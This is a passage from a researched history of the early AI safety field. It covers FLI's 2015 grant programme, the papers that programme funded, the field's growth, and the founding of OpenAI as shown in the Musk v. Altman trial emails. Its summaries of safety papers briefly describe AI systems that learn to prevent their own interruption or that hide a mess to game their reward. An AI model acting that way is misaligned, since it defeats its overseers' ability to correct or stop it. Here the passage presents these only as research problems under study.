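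Hinton and Bengio, the most famous researchers to have changed their minds, did so in 2023, eight years after signing the January letter. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the danger. He told The New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even longer, and that he no longer thought so. He explained why to MIT Technology Review. Large language models such as GPT-4 seemed to know far more than any person despite having far fewer connections than a human brain, which suggested to him that they might have a better way of learning. Identical copies of a model could also share whatever one of them learned, which people cannot do. Hinton had already told Khatchadourian in 2015 that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, so the change in 2023 was mostly in his estimate of how much time was left.

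Bengio's views changed more. In an August 2023 essay on his website about the psychology of facing such risks, he wrote that for most of his career he had thought little about harmful uses of his research, because its results seemed so far from human abilities. After ChatGPT, he cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years. He also acknowledged that researchers like to feel good about their work, which makes it hard to take such a danger seriously. He had known of the arguments for years and had signed the letter, but had not acted on them.

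Both men said the new systems were the main reason they changed their minds, and few people were better placed to judge those systems. But people do not always know what has influenced them, and Bengio's account is consistent with the earlier campaign having had some influence. Once ChatGPT had alarmed him, he began to read about AI safety, on which far less had been written in 2014, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make a very capable AI controllable.

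## What did Musk's donation pay for, and did the field grow because of it?

Bengio could read about AI safety in 2023 because people had been researching it for years, some of them with Elon Musk's money. Musk gave FLI $10 million in January 2015, and by July FLI had chosen 37 projects to share about $7 million from him and Open Philanthropy. The grants paid for some influential papers and brought respected professors into the field. It is harder to show that the grants or the Puerto Rico conference led to the workshops, research centres and government programmes that followed.

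### From gift to call for proposals

FLI announced the gift on 15 January, four days after it published the open letter. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes Musk as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He added that he agreed with them and so was committing the money. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), FLI's announcement of the awards that summer, also says the researchers' agreement moved him to give.

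This account is a little too simple, since Tegmark had arranged for Musk to tell the guests in Puerto Rico about the gift a week before the letter came out. Musk may have seen the guests come to agree over the weekend, but he had been worried about AI long before that. FLI did not say in its announcements who had asked him for the money. His statement still helped the campaign, because it presented a worried billionaire's gift as a response to expert opinion.

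FLI planned to spend $6 million in the first round. *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do good as efficiently as possible), reproduced FLI's call for applications. Applicants had until 1 March to send a first proposal of 300 to 1,000 words. They could seek funding for a single project or a new centre, in fields ranging from machine learning to law, economics and education.

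### How FLI chose

About 300 researchers asked for a total of $105 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), so FLI could fund about a fifteenth of that. Sixteen reviewers narrowed down the short proposals and invited the finalists to write longer ones, and a panel decided the awards at a meeting in late June.

Open Philanthropy added money while the competition was under way. Its staff read the first-round proposals with help from Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised them, and decided that $6 million would leave good projects unfunded. In May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million more, and they eventually gave $1,186,000. Amodei also joined the review panel, where he argued for a second look at eleven proposals. Ten of them advanced and four won grants. Open Philanthropy believed that these four would probably not have won grants without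 him.

The extra money also solved an accounting problem. FLI had to spend Musk's $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If every winning project had lasted two years, FLI could have spent only $4 million. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such condition, so it could cover the shorter projects. An Open Philanthropy staff member also reworked the budgets of about ten other projects to fit the three years.

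Some good applicants dropped out. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it capped university overheads at 15% of each grant. Open Philanthropy spoke to several applicants who wondered whether so little money was worth the trouble. It suspected that these doubts were one reason why strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between rounds, and why deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI, was under-represented among the winners.

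Many of the people involved had ties to each other. Stuart Russell sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, had helped to write the research priorities on which FLI based the competition, and won the largest project grant. Daniel Dewey, another author of the priorities, helped to run the competition while working at Bostrom's institute, which won the largest grant of all. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) disclosed that MIRI's director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and that his predecessor now worked there. (GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had not yet separated.)

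The field was so small that FLI could hardly have found knowledgeable judges who didn't know the applicants. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had judged proposals on their quality and favoured neither established academics nor existing safety researchers, but it was too closely involved to be a neutral witness. It did, however, complain that FLI, which was asking it for money at the time, had made the first round of proposals sound stronger than they were.

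### Four totals for one programme

FLI has published several figures for the size of the programme. The largest, $11 million, is in the headline of FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* and evidently includes Open Philanthropy's grant and all of Musk's $10 million, even the $4 million that FLI was keeping for later. The annual report gives $7.1 million for the first round, which is close to the $7,186,000 FLI had available, but the 37 awards it lists add up to $6,704,830. A later FLI page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives a total of $6.5 million.

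The listed awards add up to about $6.7 million, which is the best figure for what FLI promised. The $7.1 million was probably the budget, and some projects may later have received less than planned. FLI paid in instalments, and by the end of 2016 it had spent roughly $4.8 million on AI research.

Open Philanthropy supplied about a sixth of the $7 million budget. *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015) described the whole sum as part of Musk's gift, which gave him slightly too much credit. About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding cut-off before Open Philanthropy promised its money, though FLI might have funded some of them anyway by trimming other grants.

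These were the six largest recipients:

| Recipient | Award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 | A centre for AI strategy and policy, shared with Cambridge |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 | Machines that learn human values |
| MIRI, in two grants | $299,310 | Theory of alignment; forecasting the progress of AI |
| Francesca Rossi, Padua | $275,000 | Ethical limits on systems that help groups decide |
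| Percy Liang, Stanford | $255,160 | Systems that detect their own failures |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | $250,000 | Dependable reasoning about probabilities |

Bostrom's centre received more than a fifth of the money. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom said it would help Oxford build the world's largest group of computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts working on the subject. Most awards were much smaller. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's forecasting project at MIRI, received $49,310. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected this to pay for a part-time researcher for about a year. Other winners studied who should be liable when a robot breaks the law, how people could keep control of autonomous weapons, and how AI would affect jobs.

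### What the projects produced

Several of the projects addressed problems that Bostrom had described in *Superintelligence*. Russell's group at Berkeley worked on how a machine could learn what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer people's goals from their behaviour, but a robot that watches someone fetch coffee should not conclude that it wants coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Russell and three colleagues, treats the problem as a game played by a person and a robot. Both score points according to the person's goal, but only the person knows that goal. The person therefore has a reason to teach, and the robot has a reason to watch carefully and ask when it is unsure. The method still depends on the robot having an accurate model of how people behave.

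Owain Evans, who received $227,212 at Oxford, worked on that weakness. Programs that infer people's goals usually assume that people choose the best way of reaching them. If a student puts off an essay until midnight, such a program may conclude that she wanted to write it at midnight. Evans and two colleagues built procrastination and ignorance into the program's model of the person, so it could infer that she had wanted to finish earlier but failed.

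Bostrom's grant supported research on the off switch. A program that learns from rewards loses reward if people often interrupt it during a certain task, so it may learn to avoid the task or prevent the interruption. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind showed how such a program could learn as though nobody would interrupt it in future. They found that one common learning method already did this and that another needed only a small change. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) credits DeepMind's part in the paper, and the press coverage, with making concern about control more respectable.

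At MIRI, Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative to machines that always take the highest-scoring action, as Bostrom's paperclip factory does. Her "quantilizer" ranks the actions an ordinary person might take by how well they serve the goal, then picks one at random from, say, the best tenth. Any given action is then at most ten times as likely as it would be for the person. If the person would do something disastrous once in a million times, the machine would do so at most ten times in a million. In general, picking from the best fraction *q* multiplies the risk by at most 1/*q*. A smaller *q* gives better results but a weaker guarantee, and the method helps little with tasks that need an action no ordinary person would try.

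FLI counted 43 "published, peer-reviewed papers" from its grant recipients by the end of 2016, but the list in its annual report includes a technical report by Bostrom and several of MIRI's working papers. Some of the other papers could easily have appeared without any interest in safety. One that FLI credits to Russell's grant is about helping programs look further ahead when they plan, which makes them more capable. Four of Ermon's are on technical problems in statistics and counting. FLI argued that they would make it easier to prove AI systems reliable, which is plausible, since the priorities document had recommended work on verification. But Ermon might well have written them anyway.

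Open Philanthropy had the same worry. When it reviewed the programme after a year and a half, it had become more concerned that researchers would describe their existing work as safety research without changing it. Dewey, who had by then joined its staff, thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought nine more were promising enough that the foundation might have funded them itself, and that they probably would not have happened without the competition. Eight grants had gone to effective altruists who would probably have done something similar anyway. Dewey had helped to run the competition, and FLI's staff read the review before publication. Both would tend to make the review more favourable, so its lukewarm conclusions are fairly credible.

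The foundation was also surprised by how little many of the projects cost. Many ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than the foundation expected a single graduate student to cost. Grants of that size could encourage a professor to try a new subject but were too small to keep a laboratory running.

### Workshops and a common agenda

FLI was quick to claim credit for later developments, but the dates contradict at least one of its claims. Its 2015 report presents the first workshop on AI, ethics and society at AAAI's annual conference as a result of the Puerto Rico meeting. But Conn places the AAAI conference in January 2015, the same month as the meeting. Organisers plan such workshops months ahead, so they must have started work on this one before the meeting.

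FLI has a better claim to credit for some of the later events, which might not have taken place without its money and organisers. Its volunteers helped to organise a symposium on the social effects of machine learning at NIPS, one of the field's two leading conferences, in December 2015. In 2016 the other leading conference, ICML, held a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford student, ran it with support from the grant programme, and Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped to build the field.

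Musk's donation is less directly connected to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, probably the most influential safety paper of 2016. Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and three colleagues at Google and OpenAI published it in June. The paper illustrates five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because it wasn't instructed to avoid it, or cover up a mess so that it no longer detects one. It might need human approval more often than people have time to give it. It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or use habits that were safe in an office in a factory where they are dangerous. A machine-learning researcher could start work on any of these problems without having an opinion about superintelligence.

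Three of the six authors had taken part in FLI's competition. Amodei had judged proposals, Christiano had won $50,000 for research on human oversight, and Steinhardt had won $88,050 for a summer programme. The competition probably had some influence, but all three were already interested in the subject. Amodei had commented on a draft of Altman's post about superhuman machines before the first proposals were due. Open Philanthropy, which was in a good position to know, said only that it was "possible" that taking part had increased Amodei's engagement with AI safety.

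### New centres and a new funder

Open Philanthropy named AI risk as a priority in March 2015, two months after the conference, and began working closely with FLI as soon as FLI called for proposals. Karnofsky had been studying the subject critically since at least 2011, so the foundation would probably have reached it eventually. But the competition gave it something to fund immediately and a chance to see which researchers had good ideas. It was impressed by how quickly FLI had brought such people together. The competition's influence on Open Philanthropy was probably the most important indirect effect of Musk's gift, because the foundation went on to spend far more on AI safety than he had given.

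An early example was the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell opened at Berkeley in August 2016 with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. The foundation called the centre "an important component of our efforts to help build the field". Open Philanthropy had come across Russell's research on human values in the competition, and his FLI grant had let the Berkeley group produce some results before the centre opened. But Russell had already warned the public about AI in May 2014, and as one of the field's best-known professors he could probably have found money for a centre without FLI.

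Cambridge opened its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence that October, with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, calls the Puerto Rico conference a "landmark event" and lists both new centres among the achievements of people in AI who campaigned over the technology's effects. The conference may have helped persuade the trust that the subject was serious, but there is little direct evidence that it did. Cambridge already had CSER, which predated FLI. The earliest group on Belfield's list, which studied fairness in machine learning, dates from December 2014. Its members were concerned with biased decisions rather than extinction, and they didn't need Musk or Bostrom to get started.

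### Attention from governments

The clearest evidence that the campaign influenced a government agency involves the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's academic research. An NSF programme director contacted Russell partly because of the January 2015 letter, and Russell then argued for adding a few lines similar to FLI's language to a call for proposals on intelligent systems. Open Philanthropy, which reported this, concluded that professors like Russell had more influence on such agencies than it had thought. It also wondered whether the American military's new programme on "explainable" AI was partly due to the publicity around FLI's grants, but said it had no specific evidence.

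FLI also points out that the White House's October 2016 reports on AI cited its open letters. FLI's campaign had helped to bring AI to the government's attention, but the main report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. The administration was more interested in jobs, fairness and the safety of systems such as driverless cars.

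FLI similarly claims that its letter on autonomous weapons contributed to a United Nations decision to set up a group of government experts. It may have, but Belfield notes that countries had agreed in late 2013, before FLI existed, to start considering such weapons.

### From five people to several hundred

By Soares's count, fewer than five people worked full-time on alignment in mid-2014. Stephen McAleese estimated in a LessWrong post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, that the equivalent of about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. For policy and other non-technical work, his estimates were about 100 and 500.

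These figures overstate how much the technical field grew, because they don't all count the same work. Comparing them directly gives sixtyfold growth between 2014 and 2022, a doubling about every sixteen months, and then one more doubling in three years. But Soares counted only alignment, whereas McAleese also included work such as making systems reliable and studying how they function inside. Some people were already doing that work in 2014 without calling it AI safety. The growth was still very large, and in percentage terms much of it came before ChatGPT.

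Funding has grown too. FLI's awards came to roughly $2 million a year, several times what MIRI had spent in 2011. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million in a single call for technical safety research, six times what FLI awarded in 2015. Nobody can give a reliable total for the field, because AI companies now employ many of its researchers and do not publish what they spend on them.

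### Would deep learning have done it anyway?

The best alternative explanation for this growth is that AI became much better. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, years earlier than many experts had expected. Companies that wanted to sell AI needed it to behave reliably, and students wanted to work on an exciting technology. Researchers at Google had already shown in 2013 that changes to a picture too small for people to see could make a neural network misidentify it. That discovery, which owed nothing to FLI, started a large field of research on making networks robust.

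Deep learning also determined what most safety researchers study. Today they mostly test, train and examine large neural networks, something the winners of the 2015 competition seldom did. If FLI had funded no papers, the technical side of the field might look much the same now.

But better AI does not explain everything that happened in 2015 and 2016. FLI chose its grant recipients eight months before AlphaGo's victory. Companies had a commercial reason to stop an image classifier from making mistakes, but much less reason to ask whether a future machine would let people switch it off. Most people who worked on that question in those years already belonged to the network of advocates, or encountered the question through the conference, the grants or Open Philanthropy. MIRI, for example, prepared six summer workshops and a programme for new researchers because it expected interest to rise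 after Puerto Rico.

Musk's gift therefore probably made the field grow a few years earlier than it otherwise would have. The early start mattered because researchers take years to train. When companies and donors wanted to hire many more safety researchers after 2022, several hundred people already knew the subject, and some had begun with a small grant from FLI. How valuable the early start was depends on whether the same campaign also sped up the development of the powerful AI that those researchers were supposed to make safe.

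## How did concern about AI risk lead to OpenAI?

In the year Musk gave FLI $10 million for safety research, he also helped found OpenAI, a laboratory to build the technology he feared. Its explicit goal, according to The New York Times (2018), was to create superintelligence with safeguards. The earliest known proposal for the laboratory is an email that Altman sent Musk in May 2015. Altman thought nobody could stop people from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should therefore do it first. Musk already distrusted Google, and over the next six months he became the project's most important backer.

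Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he filed in 2024 and lost in 2026, put many of the founders' emails on the public record. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from the lawsuit and others that OpenAI published in its own defence. Each side had reason to choose messages that suited it, so the record probably has gaps. But the founders wrote the 2015 emails before they fell out, whereas they gave their testimony and many of their interviews afterwards.

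| Date in 2015 | Event | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May | Musk warns President Obama about AI | Musk's later interviews and testimony |
| 25 May | Altman suggests a "Manhattan Project for AI" | Email |
| 24 June | Musk accepts Altman's outline of a laboratory | Email |
| July | Musk and Larry Page quarrel at a party | Later accounts by Musk and guests, who disagree on the date |
| Summer | Musk and Altman dine with AI researchers | Later interviews |
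| 14 August | DeepMind's ethics board meets at SpaceX | Later interviews |
| October and November | Musk and Altman discuss money, control and safety | Emails |
| 8 December | OpenAI becomes a Delaware non-profit | Company records |
| 11 December | Ilya Sutskever commits and OpenAI launches | Emails |

### Musk, DeepMind and Google

Around 2012 Musk had lunch with Demis Hassabis in the canteen at SpaceX and told him that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that it would, as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow the colonists there. Musk had not thought of this and was speechless, according to *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 people (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). He soon invested in Hassabis's company, DeepMind.

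When large companies began bidding for DeepMind, its founders set two conditions. The buyer could not use their technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google. Musk made a profit, but without his stake he lost the insight into DeepMind's progress that he had wanted when he invested.

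Musk looked for other ways to influence the technology. Greenspun's *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* reproduces a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk about a series of dinners at which Musk, Thiel, the investor Reid Hoffman and others discussed how to counter Google and promote AI safety. In May 2015 Musk also met President Obama alone and suggested regulation. Musk told Isaacson that "Obama got it", but he came away thinking the president would do nothing about it. He described the same meeting in court in 2026, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Both accounts are Musk's own, so they are better evidence of how he remembers giving up on government than of what Obama thought.

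### The quarrel with Larry Page

Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had been Musk's friend for more than a decade. Metz and colleagues report that in July 2015, at Musk's 44th birthday party in California's wine country, the two men argued about whether AI would benefit humanity or destroy it. Page expected people to merge with intelligent machines, and he thought that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that the machines would then destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future.

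They almost certainly had such an argument. Two guests at the party spoke to the newspaper, and Tegmark described a similar late-night debate between the two men in *Life 3.0*, years before the lawsuit gave anyone a reason to embellish it. In Tegmark's version, Page worried that fear of AI would delay a digital utopia. Musk's version is harsher. He testified that Page thought it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity so long as the AI survived (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*).

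Page held a serious philosophical position. If a digital mind could think and feel as people do, preferring humans just for being human might be a prejudice, as the insult implied. Page could accept everything Bostrom had written about the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence and still welcome one, provided that its existence was worth more than what it replaced. That condition matters because a machine could win the competition for resources without having any experiences or aims worth preserving, as in Bostrom's example of the paperclip factory. Musk's simpler objection was that he wanted humans to survive.

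Musk told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The emails make this hard to accept as stated. If the quarrel took place in July 2015, Altman had proposed the laboratory about two months earlier, and Musk had agreed to his outline in June. Isaacson's biography places the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013. If that is right, the quarrel came before the emails, but Musk went two years without starting a laboratory in response.

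A bitter argument with Page in July could help explain why Musk became so much more involved in the laboratory. In June, Altman was asking him to help govern it and perhaps visit once a month. By November, Musk was promising to cover whatever other donors failed to give.

### "Someone other than Google"

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether his firm, Y Combinator, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit, but the researchers would be paid like the staff of a successful start-up. Musk replied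 two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

In the email, Altman used the fear he had expressed in his February blog post as a reason to build superhuman machines. His argument works if AI will arrive whatever anyone does, if it matters who builds it first, and if another laboratory would not make the existing ones hurry. Altman stated the first point, assumed the second and did not raise the third. His comparison with the Manhattan Project was apt in a way he may not have intended. Many of that project's scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first, but Germany turned out not to be close to building one.

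Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future, and said it seemed the safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". He wanted to begin with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

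Altman also mentioned a letter about regulation, which he and Musk had evidently discussed before. He proposed holding it back until the laboratory was under way, when he could present it as the result of thinking about what limits the world needed. He was happy to leave Musk's name off, and suspected that more people would support the letter once they knew about the laboratory. He had publicly called for regulation that winter, but now wanted to start the laboratory first. Musk replied to the whole email, "Agree on all."

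### The ethics board at SpaceX

Seven weeks later, on 14 August, Musk hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board in a conference room next to his office at SpaceX. Three people familiar with the meeting described it to Metz and colleagues.

Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, described the meeting in an interview with Mounk, *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman warned the board that people who lost their jobs to AI would come after its makers with pitchforks. Eric Schmidt of Google replied that new jobs had always replaced old ones. Mallaby called the meeting a disaster because Musk chaired it and had set up OpenAI to compete with DeepMind. OpenAI did not yet exist, but the emails support Mallaby's main point that Musk had already agreed to help create a rival to DeepMind when he chaired a board that was supposed to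 supervise it.

The board never met again. DeepMind and Google then negotiated for three years over how to give outsiders a say in the technology, but Google would not accept the idea. This partly vindicates Musk's distrust of Google, since the safeguard DeepMind had won did not last. But Musk may have helped discredit the board, because Google could hardly be expected to share its plans with a future competitor. The surviving accounts do not show whether Musk told the others about his plans with Altman.

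### Recruiting Brockman and Sutskever

That summer Musk and Altman had dinner with several researchers at the Rosewood, a hotel in Silicon Valley. Metz and colleagues write that this dinner led to OpenAI. Isaacson also writes that the two men decided at a small dinner in the area to found the laboratory. But the June emails show that Musk and Altman had already agreed on the main points, so the dinner probably mattered more for recruiting than for the idea itself.

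Isaacson writes that one question at the dinner was whether a few AI systems controlled by large corporations would be safer than many independent ones. The founders decided that many would be safer, because they could check each other, much as people work together to stop a criminal.

One of the first recruits was Greg Brockman, previously the chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, who took charge of hiring. Researchers were already expensive. In 2012 Google had paid $44 million for a company consisting of Geoffrey Hinton and two of his graduate students, after an auction in which Baidu and Microsoft also bid. One of the students was Ilya Sutskever, whom OpenAI wanted as its leading scientist.

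OpenAI at first offered its researchers $175,000 a year and a small share in Y Combinator's start-ups. One of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, according to an email Brockman wrote the following February. Brockman wanted OpenAI to present itself as a neutral group and to shift the conversation to humanity winning rather than any one company. He thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract talented people. The founders may well have believed what they said about benefiting humanity, but they also needed it to recruit people at lower salaries.

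On 11 December, the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make large counter-offers to everyone at OpenAI, and that its people were "literally cornering" researchers at the NIPS conference. He suggested raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. When Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a firm yes, Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word, with the announcement due at 1:30 that afternoon. The next day, everyone on the founding team got a $100,000 rise.

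Sutskever was one of Google's best scientists, and by Musk's account his move also ended Musk's friendship with Page. Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again, and Fortune (2023) described the fight over Sutskever as a big reason for the break. Metz and colleagues, however, say that the two stopped speaking soon after the July party.

### Who would hold the second key?

The founders spent the autumn discussing how to stop their laboratory from doing harm. In *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field describes an October email in which Altman proposed a "Safety Board", with himself and Musk as its first members. The board would act as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, like the second of the two keys needed to launch a nuclear missile. Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

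By 20 November the plan no longer included a separate board. Altman suggested a non-profit called YC AI, with Musk, Sutskever and himself as directors and two outsiders to be added later. Its bylaws would require the directors' consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Musk was more concerned about the structure than about this rule. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator, and thought it would "probably" be better to have an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it.

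Musk soon changed his mind. After a call with Brockman later that month, he proposed in an email an independent, purely non-profit organisation with a clear focus on "strong AI distributed widely to humanity". In their later dispute, OpenAI (2024) quoted the earlier email to show that Musk had questioned the non-profit structure from the beginning, while Musk could point to the second. Together, the emails show that Musk had not settled on a legal form three weeks before the launch.

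Musk described DeepMind's approach as "one-ring-to-rule-them-all", after the ring in Tolkien's novels that gives its owner power over everyone else, and suggested calling the laboratory "Freemind" to convey the opposite. He admitted that the work would take time from SpaceX and Tesla, but wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "then action should follow belief".

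Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and told them to announce $1 billion. "This is real," he wrote, promising to provide whatever others did not. OpenAI says the non-profit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk testified that he had given about $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. By then, the $1 billion announcement had already made a new laboratory with a handful of staff look like a serious competitor.

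### The launch

OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware on 8 December 2015, according to a court filing by its lawyers (OpenAI, 2025). That same day, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the public announcement's opening paragraphs. Musk's draft described a non-profit research company that would advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without having to make money. The company would spread AI as widely as possible, as an extension of individual human wills, so that no one held too much of its power. Altman shortened the draft but kept its main ideas.

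Neither draft of those paragraphs mentioned extinction, the control problem or a veto on dangerous releases. A reader would have gathered that the founders feared AI in the hands of a few, but not that both had publicly called it a threat to humanity's existence. Brockman had wanted the message to appeal to researchers, and Musk wanted the public to root for OpenAI. An announcement about human extinction might have put off both audiences, for the same reasons that FLI had kept such language out of its open letter.

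Many people recognised the fear anyway. Three days after the launch, a columnist for Fortune (2015) asked whether readers were frightened of intelligent machines dominating humankind, and answered, "Me neither." The history he had studied suggested to him that people eventually harness technology. On launch day, Musk had written to the new staff that larger organisations outgunned them "by a ridiculous margin", but that they had right on their side.

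### The 2026 trial

Musk left OpenAI in February 2018 after a struggle over who would control it, and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In his lawsuit he accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity by turning it into a business. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. It made new documents public, including the October email about a second key, and the founders had to give their accounts under oath.

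Musk testified that the only way to stop AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, though he later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. He said that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman instead emphasised the danger of concentrated control. In a remark plainly about Musk as well as Google, he told the court that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that its founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions.

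The case ended on 18 May 2026, when the nine jurors found after two hours of deliberation that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether the founders had broken a promise or why they had founded OpenAI. Musk vowed to appeal.

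Musk and Altman agree that Musk was essential to OpenAI's founding. In February 2023 Altman texted him, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you," according to court papers quoted by Fortune (2026). Altman was trying to soothe an angry former friend, so he had reason to be generous. But the emails from 2015 support his statement, since Musk promised money and offered to telephone any recruit who hesitated.

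### Fear, control, rivalry and ambition

Mallaby describes the founding of OpenAI as a competition over safety. Musk and Altman set out to be more responsible than DeepMind, whose founders had also started out worried about AI's dangers. His account explains why people who feared AI kept founding companies to build it, but it does not show how much of the competition was about safety.

Fear of catastrophe was surely one motive, since Altman and Musk had both described the danger in public before they had a laboratory to promote. Altman's private emails are weaker evidence than they seem, because he was seeking Musk's support and knew what Musk feared. Musk's remark that action should follow belief is stronger evidence, because he was explaining why he would act against his own interest.

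The most common fear in the emails is that one company would control AI. Altman raised it in his first message, and Musk's proposed name for the laboratory reflected it. In April 2016, when a journalist asked Musk to respond to criticism from Mark Zuckerberg, Musk told an aide that it was wise to be cautious about AI and to keep its power out of the hands of any one company or person. "That is why we created OpenAI," he added. This is probably the best short statement of his reasons. He wrote it for the press, but only four months after the launch and long before the lawsuit.

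Musk's feelings about DeepMind were also partly personal. Brockman testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis, and that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was whether Hassabis was evil, according to The Verge's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI had to hire the best people or "get whipped". Rivalry and fear are difficult to separate here, because someone who sincerely believed that DeepMind's success would be a disaster would also be desperate to beat it.

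One way to tell them apart is to look at what Musk wanted when he might have held the power himself. In 2017, when the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he said that this would change quickly and that a board of twelve or more would eventually take over. Brockman and Sutskever still objected, telling him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose. By then, at least, Musk did not fully apply his objection to concentrated power to himself. In 2015, however, he had accepted plans in which he would be one of five people making decisions.

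Altman's ambition is harder to judge. He proposed to create the first general AI, an ambitious aim for a project whose stated purpose was caution. After working with him for nearly two years, Brockman and Sutskever were still unsure of his motives. In the same 2017 email, they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals and why being chief executive mattered so much to him.

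Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* quotes a blunter opinion from Anthony Aguirre, the FLI founder who had once welcomed Musk's money. Asked about the trial, he doubted that anyone still believed love of humanity was driving the industry. "It's power," he said. Power may explain the industry in 2026, but OpenAI's founding in 2015 had other causes too. Musk and Altman feared AI, and because they believed nobody could stop it, they decided to build it rather than campaign against it. They also distrusted Google, which became their opponent. Ambition probably made this reasoning easier to accept, because it put the two of them in charge of something important.

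### Did the idea come from Puerto Rico?

Posts on AI risk forums sometimes say that FLI's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico inspired Musk to start OpenAI. None of the released emails or the reported testimony supports this. Altman, who made the first known proposal, did not attend the conference and did not mention it when he wrote to Musk in May. Testifying under oath, Musk instead traced OpenAI to his quarrel with Page. One person who repeated the conference story online had heard that a conversation with Hassabis there was the trigger, but could find no source for that detail.

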